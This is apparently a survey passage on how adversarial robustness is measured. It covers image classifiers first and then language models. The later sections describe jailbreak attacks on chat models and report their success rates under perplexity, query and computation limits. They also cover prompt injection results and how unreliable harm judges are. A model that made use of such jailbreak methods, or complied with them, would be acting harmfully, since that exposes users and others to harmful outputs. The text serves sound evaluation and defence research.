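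All networks should also receive the same input. Suppose one network takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and another takes 384 × 384, or 2.9 times as many pixels. If Elastic spreads the same L2 limit evenly over each picture's pixels, it bends the larger picture only about a third as much relative to its width. The second network would look more robust because its attack was gentler. Zimmerli and colleagues used each network's standard preprocessing, which suits someone choosing between finished products but mixes the effects of resolution and network.

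A less visible error can occur when software rescales pixel values before classification. The software commonly divides them by about 0.22 for ResNets and by 0.5 for some vision transformers. If an evaluator applied an L∞ limit of 4/255 after this step instead of before it, the limit would allow changes to the original picture of about 0.9/255 for the ResNet and 2/255 for the transformer.

Encoders such as CLIP don't come with a list of ImageNet classes, so testers must choose how to get class predictions from them. Zimmerli and colleagues had CLIP compare each picture with phrases like "a photo of a dog". For some other encoders, they trained a new final layer and left the rest unchanged. Many of the remaining networks had learned the ImageNet classes throughout training. Differences in robustness can come from the final classification step as well as from the encoder.

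An evaluator should attack each network separately, using the same nominal distortion limits for all of them, with enough steps and a suitable loss for each. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, pictures optimised against transformers failed to fool ResNets, and vice versa. An evaluator who made all the test pictures with a ResNet would therefore overstate the robustness of transformers. For each network, the evaluator should also check whether more steps, a larger step size or a different loss lowers accuracy further.

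Scores such as mUAR and the competitiveness ratio also require the same reference networks for every family, as Kang and colleagues recommend for mUAR. If each family had its own reference, a weak family could score well because its reference was weak.

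## What does a score say about attacks outside the suite?

Even a fair comparison of two networks covers only the attacks in the suite. UA2 is meant to indicate how robust a model would be to attacks its developers did not expect, so using it means generalizing from eight known attacks to unknown ones. This is reasonable only if the eight attacks resemble those that come later and developers haven't trained or tuned their defences on the eight.

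### Keeping the test attacks out of development

Kaufmann and colleagues address the second condition with a held-out rule, which forbids a defence from using any attack in the test. Developers in ordinary machine learning keep test pictures out of training for a similar reason, since a model can do well on familiar pictures and badly on new ones. The rule also covers tuning, so a developer who never trains on the Snow attack, but tries twenty settings of a defence and keeps the one that does best against Snow, has broken it.

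Developers can tune on the eleven extra attacks or use them for a fuller test, but not both for the same defence. Once a developer has tuned on them, a good result against them is little evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks.

The separation is also incomplete because some extra attacks resemble core attacks. Whirlpool and Klotski move parts of the picture, as Elastic does, while Fog and Polkadot draw over it, as Snow and Kaleidoscope do. A stricter split would keep whole families apart, for example by tuning only on attacks that draw over the picture and testing only on attacks that move pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues adapted Elastic from an attack called StAdv, and some of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested were trained on StAdv, so Elastic is hardly unforeseen for those networks.

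Compliance is hard to check because the code for all nineteen attacks is public. Information can also leak without anyone breaking the rule, because researchers see which methods scored well and build on those. Suppose twenty groups develop defences that are equally good against future attacks, but chance differences on the eight core attacks give their UA2 scores a standard deviation of two points. The highest scorer will typically be almost four points above the average, and is the most likely to attract attention.

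RobustBench faces a similar problem because it tests every model with AutoAttack. To keep developers from fitting their defences too closely to it, Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model. A suite can similarly add new kinds of attack, as Dai and colleagues plan to do with MultiRobustBench. A new attack tests older defences fairly because their developers could not have tuned on it.

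### Full, partial and no knowledge

In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues use two sets of attacks to describe what a developer knows. The set $K$ contains the attacks that can occur in the test, and $K_{\text{learner}}$ contains those the developer may use when choosing a model.

| Knowledge | Relation between the sets | Defences that Dai and colleagues place here |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $K=K_{\text{learner}}$ | The "max" and averaging strategies, Meta Noise Generation |
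| Partial | The sets overlap but differ | Perceptual adversarial training, variation regularization |
| None | The sets have no attack in common | A method by Jin and Rinard that uses random changes instead of attacks |

They treat robustness as a game that the developer wins if the model's error on $K$ is at most $\gamma$ times the lowest error any model could reach, where $\gamma$ is a threshold set in advance. The comparison with the best possible model matters because some attacks may be too strong for any defence.

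A defence's category also depends on the test. Meta Noise Generation counts as a full-knowledge defence when researchers test it on the L1, L2 and L∞ attacks it was trained on. It counts as a partial-knowledge defence on MultiRobustBench, which adds warps and colour changes, and as a no-knowledge defence on the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA, because none of them is an ordinary norm-ball attack. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge more realistic than no knowledge for image classification, since real attackers can use the known attacks as well as new ones.

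The MultiRobustBench leaderboard lists the share of test cases each model saw in training. The share is 8.84% (16 of 181 cases) for the leader on average competitiveness ratio and 11.60% (21 cases) for the leader on the worst-case ratio, which trained on perceptual attacks. The second figure understates what that model had seen, because the perceptual attack contains a large portion of the other attacks used to test this kind of training, as Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. A model can therefore train on many of the pictures an attack would produce without training on that attack itself.

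### How much the ranking depends on the eight attacks

DINOv2 ViT-large has a UA2 of 27.7%, and the L∞-trained ViT-base has 25.8%. The lead of 1.9 points is the average of eight very different results, here in percent:

| Attack | DINOv2 | ViT-base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | −38.3 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | +16.3 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | −7.5 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | +3.9 |
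| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | +38.1 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | +5.3 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | −12.9 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | +10.4 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 22.5 points. If the eight attacks were a random sample, the standard error of the average difference would be $22.5/\sqrt{8}$, or about 7.9 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −17 to +21, so the data would be compatible with a large advantage for either network.

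Kaufmann and colleagues report that UA2 varies by at most 0.1 points between random seeds. This variation comes from repeating the same eight attacks, so it doesn't show how much UA2 would change with eight different ones.

Removing Kaleidoscope would put ViT-base ahead by 3.3 points, while removing JPEG would extend DINOv2's lead to 7.7. Of the 70 possible sets of four attacks from the eight, DINOv2 leads in 40 and ViT-base in 30. ViT-base leads in every set that includes JPEG but not Kaleidoscope, and DINOv2 leads in every set that includes Kaleidoscope but not JPEG. If the gap between the two models kept varying this much from attack to attack, a benchmark would need about 550 independent attacks before a 1.9-point lead was twice its standard error.

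Other comparisons in the same results are more secure:

| Comparison | Average difference | Range over the attacks | Standard error | Attacks on which the first network is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and ViT-base (L∞) | 1.9 | −38.3 to 38.1 | 7.9 | 5 of 8 |
| ViT-base and ConvNeXt-base (both L∞) | 3.5 | −3.1 to 13.6 | 1.8 | 6 of 8 |
| ResNet-50 trained on L2 and on L∞ | 3.9 | −4.5 to 32.8 | 4.2 | 4 of 8 |
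| ResNet-50 with and without CutMix | 4.5 | 0.1 to 13.5 | 1.7 | 8 of 8 |
| ViT-base (L∞) and standard ResNet-50 | 24.3 | 8.1 to 52.6 | 5.5 | 8 of 8 |

CutMix's gain is only slightly larger than the L2-trained network's lead over the L∞-trained one, but it is far more consistent, so a user has better reason to expect it to carry over to a ninth attack. The scores are still low in absolute terms.

These standard errors are only a rough guide because they assume that the designers drew the attacks independently from a fixed population of possible attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues instead chose varied and effective attacks from those that were differentiable and worked on any image dataset. Choosing for variety may make the average more stable than a random draw would, and choosing for effectiveness probably makes accuracy lower than it would be under a typical attack. Physical stickers had no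 chance of being selected, and no formula can correct for that. The uncertainty from the choice of attacks matters when UA2 is used to predict robustness to unforeseen attacks, but not when someone is interested only in these eight.

### Does one attack predict another?

Across the ten networks in the main ImageNet-UA results, accuracy under JPEG and accuracy under Snow have a correlation of 0.89, as do accuracy under Elastic and accuracy under Gabor. But the four correlations of JPEG or Snow with Elastic or Gabor are all between −0.15 and 0. Ten networks are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and Kaufmann and colleagues picked them as strong models or as baselines, not at random.

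An attack's appearance is evidently a poor guide to which other attacks it correlates with. Snow looks nothing like pixel noise, yet its correlation with the ordinary L∞ attack is 0.97. The adversarially trained networks mostly do well under L∞, JPEG and Snow, while large modern networks without such training do well under Elastic and Gabor. The ordinary L∞ test would predict the ranking of networks quite well under a future attack that behaves like Snow, but would be almost useless for predicting it under one that behaves like Elastic.

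Making a network more robust to one attack can make it less robust to others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained ResNet-50s against 32 attacks (five types, each at six or seven sizes). Training on Elastic attacks of size 4 and above generally raised accuracy against strong Elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types. The researchers acknowledge that any given set of attack types may not cover everything that happens in practice.

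*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* gives a theoretical reason for such conflicts. Its artificial task places the strong feature and the many weak ones on a grid, like pixels. An attacker who can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, hiding it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist the shift by ignoring those positions and relying on the remaining weak features, but small L∞ noise can alter all of these at once. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the noise but not the shift.

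Results from larger collections of models are more encouraging. *OODRobustBench* (2023) tests models on 23 changes to the images and six "threat shifts", in which the images stay familiar but the attack is new. Across 706 robust models, robustness under these shifts rises roughly linearly with ordinary robust accuracy. However, in the 2024 conference version, Li, Wang and colleagues also report training schemes that are much more robust than the baseline under threat shift and still have high ordinary robustness. A trend among existing methods may therefore be a poor predictor of how a new kind of defence will perform.

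Research on data changes that no attacker causes offers an analogy. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) finds that the best predictor of a model's error on a new shifted dataset is its error on other shifted datasets, not its error on ordinary pictures. This supports testing on a varied suite. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) finds that robustness to artificial corruptions and attacks is mostly a weak predictor of robustness to natural dataset changes, with correlations from −0.26 to 0.61. Tests seem to predict best when the new conditions are of the same general kind as the tested ones.

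### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues (2022) asked when robustness to a known attack guarantees robustness to an unknown one. They call the training attack the source, $S$, and the later attack the target, $T$. They assume that $T$ permits every picture $S$ permits, and some others. If a model is trained against L∞ attacks and later faces a warping attack, $T$ would permit all the pictures that either attack can produce.

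Their main quantity is variation. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features that a network calculates from picture $x$. In most of the experiments, these are the logits. The variation over a set of permitted pictures $N(x)$ is

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

For each original picture, this takes the two permitted versions whose features lie farthest apart, measures the distance and then averages over the originals.

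If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the network's average losses under the worst source and target attacks, the bound is

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the final layer's output can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. In the proof, the worst source picture and the worst target picture both belong to the target set, so the distance between their features can't exceed the largest feature distance between any two pictures in that set. Multiplying this largest distance by $\rho\sigma$ gives an upper bound on the difference in loss.

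The bound can hold and still be too loose to be useful. With cross-entropy loss and logits as features, $\rho\sigma$ is about 1.41. A variation of 2 would then allow the loss to rise by 2.8, which is more than the total loss of 2.3 for a model that gives ten classes equal probability. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and may predict unforeseen loss poorly.

A developer also can't measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing the target. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function $s$, which converts variation under the source into an upper limit on variation under the target:

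$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big).$$

For a linear feature extractor, doubling an L2 limit doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$. Reducing variation under the source then reduces it under the target. But if the source contains only the original picture, its variation is zero for every network, while the target's can be large, so no expansion function exists unless the choice of networks is restricted.

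Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for suitable linear extractors and norm-ball attacks. They also measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18, from 15 training runs, for each source norm. In four comparisons involving L2 and L∞ attacks, a linear function of the source variation, with a fairly small slope, bounded the target variation. This is encouraging for norm balls, but the comparisons didn't include warps or snow, and the researchers say it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

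The theory suggests a training penalty called variation regularization. For each training picture, the developer minimises

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2.$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the largest difference between the features of two attacked versions of an input. For norm-ball attacks, PGD searches for both versions at the same time.

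The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, an image counts as correct only if the network also classifies it correctly under the training attack.

| Training attack | Penalty | Unaltered | Training attack | L∞ at 12/255 | StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 at 0.5 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 at 0.5 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
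| L∞ at 8/255 | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ at 8/255 | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty helped most against StAdv, a warping attack that the norm-ball theory doesn't cover. In the L∞ case, the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost ten points. ReColor, which also counts in the last column, fooled these networks on almost no pictures where the training attack had failed, so an attack can be new to a defence without being difficult for it.

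Combining the penalty with perceptual adversarial training gave a better trade-off. With a perceptual limit of 0.5, adding the penalty raised union accuracy over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Doubling the limit to 1 without the penalty gave a similar union accuracy, 27.8%, but only 71.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The penalty reduced accuracy under the L∞ and L2 attacks by about seven points each. It also raised the UA2 of a perceptually trained network, as described earlier.

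These results are stronger evidence for the method than for a guarantee. The bound limits average loss, not the number of errors, and it requires the expansion function to hold for an attack that nobody has specified. Measuring variation requires searching for the two most different versions of a picture. If the search misses them, it underestimates the variation, just as testing with a weak attack overestimates robustness.

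### Attackers who choose

Testing on a sample of attacks can estimate a model's average robustness across the population the sample came from, but an attacker may choose attacks deliberately or use ones from outside that population. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that a model robust to several restricted kinds of attack is still vulnerable to imperceptible changes of other kinds.

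The lowest accuracy in the suite doesn't solve this problem, because a ninth attack may lower it further. Even if future attacks came from the same population as the eight core attacks, the next one would have a one in nine chance, ignoring ties, of being more damaging to a given model than all eight. Someone who tried eight new attacks would have an even chance of finding one. An attacker who designs attacks for that model should do better still.

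This is a serious objection to reading UA2 as a forecast of security, but a varied suite can still show that a defence has specialised too narrowly, even if its attacks aren't a random sample. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, for example, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 does better than the L2-trained one under the ordinary L∞ attack, by 38.9% to 34.1%, but has a lower UA2, mainly because it is much weaker against JPEG. The L∞ test alone would have missed this weakness.

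## What replaces distortion size when the input is text?

Every attack in the image suites works through settings that can change by tiny amounts, and ε limits how far they move. Text has no such settings because a language model processes it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between one token and another. Researchers instead limit how many words an attacker changes, how improbable the text becomes, or how many queries and how much computation the attack uses.

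### Why ε doesn't carry over

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from a 20-word film review changes 5% of the words and can reverse the verdict, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the verdict. Even a limit of one changed word doesn't guarantee that the label stays valid, whereas a small enough distortion limit ε does for images.

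Chat models raise a further problem because an attacker can write the whole input from scratch, which leaves no original to measure a distance from. For image classifiers, the norm ball serves as a stand-in for visual similarity because, as Rando and colleagues point out, turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. But developers want a chat model never to produce harmful output, whatever the user typed.

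The general definition of robustness still works. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{AdvRobustness}(f)=1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak{A}}\mathrm{Risk}(a,f),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\mathfrak{A}$ is the family of permitted attacks, and the risk runs from 0 to 1. The supremum picks out the most damaging attack, whereas UA2 averages over attacks. The difficulty lies in deciding what belongs in $\mathfrak{A}$.

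### Limits on edits, with people checking the meaning

AdvGLUE, a benchmark for language models that classify text, comes closest to the image suites. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For attacks on single words, they measured distortion as the share of words changed and used only one level, 15%, which allows three changes in a 20-word sentence. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, they kept the versions that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the original.

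Five people then labelled each remaining example, which entered the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label. Human-written examples and attacks that append irrelevant text, such as random web addresses, did not go through these checks.

Automatic filters and human annotators together removed around 90% of the successful attacks. The paper's abstract says that these had changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the attacks before anyone read them. Those filters rejected examples with too many changed words and examples that fooled one model but not two others. The annotators then rejected roughly half or more of the rest. Invalid edits are therefore common, but less common than the 90% figure suggests.

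ELECTRA-large scored 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE, while DeBERTa-large scored 92.67 and 60.86. The designers selected many of the AdvGLUE examples because they fooled several models, so these scores don't measure how often an attack succeeds. The designers also didn't optimise the text against the model under test, so an attacker who did might lower the scores further.

Like the image suites, AdvGLUE reports results by type of attack, and the average hides large differences. T5-large answered 69.0% correctly in tests of negation and the order of events, but 23.2% in tests of numerical reasoning. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses a successor, AdvGLUE++, and measures language models' robustness as the drop in accuracy from the original texts to the attacked ones.

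### Text and pictures in one suite

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu et al., 2026) tests decision models, which choose among supplied options instead of writing free text, on altered images and altered text. It applies ordinary corruptions to the images at five severities, and an optimised attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The text edits have no comparable levels. Instead, two external language models answer each altered question, and the question passes only if both still give the original correct answer.

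The table shows how often an attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one, before and after this check.

| Attack | Model under test | All successes | Successes that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text edits | Jev, used to build them | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| The same text edits | KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Picture corruptions | Imajev-4B | 47.2% | 26.4% |
| Optimised pictures, 8/255 | Imajev-4B, used to build them | 77.7% | 62.8% |
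| The same optimised pictures | StandardOne-8B | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The check removes about half of the text edits' successes on Jev, but only about a fifth of the optimised pictures' successes on Imajev-4B. This smaller loss is the main benefit of a small norm ball. The text edits lost more even though they had an advantage, since each text had almost eight edited versions on average and only one had to succeed and pass the check, while each picture had a single optimised version.

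But the checked figures may be too low. The benchmark discards a valid attack when the checking model fails because the question is hard or because the attack fools it too. AdvGLUE's human annotators are less likely to share a model's weaknesses, but they cost more.

### Limits on how improbable the text is

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give up on closeness to an original. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a chat model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse, and the limit concerns how unlike ordinary text such an input may be. To measure this, the researchers counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens. If $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs, the estimated probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

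$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7}.$$

If every token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 1,000. A text can contain one very rare pair and stay within the limit. With six pairs at 1 in 100 and one at 1 in a billion, the perplexity is also 1,000.

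A designer sets the perplexity limit by choosing how much ordinary text must pass. Boreiko and colleagues chose 99.9%, which gives a limit of 38,276. On 50 harmful requests to Llama2-7b, a small chat model, their strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time without a limit and 62% with this one. When they tightened the limit so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, the attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time. A lower perplexity limit restricts the attacker much as a smaller ε does, but the 95% setting also blocks one ordinary text in 20.

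Across ten models and 300 requests, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time without the limit. With the 99.9% limit, its success rate fell to almost zero, but a version adapted to search only among permitted texts succeeded 82% of the time. A test without the adapted version would have made the limit look like a nearly complete defence.

Using the same word-pair counts for every model keeps the limit the same. An evaluator could instead use each model's own estimate of how probable the text is, but the limit would then mean something different for each model. On Llama2-7b, this alternative led to the same 62% success rate but required about 4.5 times as much computation, so an evaluator who stopped early could wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

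The limit is stricter in some languages than in others. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the limit rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29.0% of the German versions and 68.7% of the Finnish ones.

### Limits on queries

A query limit counts attempts. Chat models often answer the same input differently each time, so an attacker can simply try again. Suppose there are $K$ harmful requests, and each attempt on request $i$ succeeds independently with probability $\theta_i$. The attack success rate after $N$ attempts is

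$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\big].$$

Models with the same attack success rate after one attempt can differ greatly after ten. If every request has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the rate rises from 10% to 65%. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, it stays at 10%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a related effect when they varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate for one attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of success became much more varied across requests. They argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. A rate for one attempt and a rate for the best of several attempts do not meet this condition.

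*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, ten attempts give a success rate of almost 100% under the usual rule and 35% under the stricter one. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but the usual rule is the better measure of security when a single harmful reply is enough to do damage.

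Testing thousands of attempts takes a lot of computation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small number of attempts per request to estimate the success rate at larger $N$. The estimates depend on the method's assumptions about rare successes. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten attempts will all fail 99% of the time, but at least one of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

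### Limits on computation

The number of queries is an uneven measure of effort because one attack may do a hundred times as much work per query as another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and calculating gradients adds about $4NL$. They set the attack levels with query limits of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then draw a strength curve by plotting the success rate at each limit against the average computation used up to that point.

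The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of chat models, under a gradient-based attack and an attack that uses fixed templates and less computation. Computation is in trillions of operations.

| Parameters | Gradient-based: computation to reach 50% success | Success after 10 queries | Template-based: computation to reach 50% success | Success after 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
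| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the computation needed rises twentyfold for the gradient-based attack and 2.8-fold for the template-based one. Part of this difference arises because the totals include a judge, a separate language model that decides whether each reply is harmful. By the formula, a 300-token reply from the smallest model takes 0.3 trillion operations, so ten replies would account for only 3 of the 8.2 trillion in the template-based attack. The judge accounts for the rest, and its size doesn't depend on the model under attack. Without the judge, the computation for the template-based attack would grow faster with model size. The success rates after ten queries don't include the judge's computation, and they also suggest that model size helps more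 against the gradient-based attack.

### Which parts of the image method survive

Testing many kinds of attack matters at least as much for text. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. After ten queries, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary version and 75% against the safety-trained one. The gradient-based attack succeeded 36% of the time against the ordinary version and 67% against the safety-trained one. They attribute the difference to safety training on natural-language attacks. Strong L∞ training can similarly make an image classifier too narrowly specialised.

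Lan and colleagues found a similar split between altered wording and prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the input. They tested 24 models that they had not used to select the text attacks. The model most robust to altered wording gave a wrong answer in 11.4% of those cases, but it gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of prompt injection cases.

Strength curves can also be used for text, and they can cross as they do for images. Under the attack that rewrites requests, the ordinary Qwen3-4B was more robust than the safety-trained version at low levels of computation but less robust at high levels. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that experiments with fixed computation and only a few model sizes support limited conclusions.

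Evaluators can give every model the same budget under any of these limits. A limit on computation also uses the same unit for every attack, unlike ε, but it measures the effort of finding an attack, not how much the attack changes the input. The earlier version of ImageNet-UA tried to adjust its attacks to be equally hard for models trained on them, but none of these text evaluations does this.

Held-out testing carries over to text only partly. AdvGLUE keeps about 90% of its examples secret, and developers submit their models for testing. This stops them from training on those examples, but they can still train on the published attack methods. DecisionRobust uses held-out models to test whether its attacks work on models other than those used to select them, but this doesn't test whether a defence withstands unfamiliar kinds of attack.

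Text attacks can't all share PGD as their optimiser because it needs continuous settings, so they use other search methods. Rando and colleagues report that discrete text makes gradients less effective and that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. A low attack success rate is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for pictures. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

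Text also lacks a precisely bounded set of inputs that all keep their meaning. The perplexity limit has an exact boundary, but it only restricts fluency, and a fluent text can mean something different from the original. AdvGLUE's human check does concern meaning, but it depends on the votes of five people, so an attack can't apply it while searching and the designers have to discard invalid examples afterwards.

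For chat models, even an attack's success is a matter of judgement, because someone must decide whether the reply is harmful. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the label. Boreiko and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human labels on 2,000 replies. The judges agreed with people on 77% to 92% of the replies, and the most accurate judge still missed 18% of the successful attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* describes such judges as often only slightly better than random guessing. Two evaluators can therefore run the same attack on the same model with the same budget and report different success rates.
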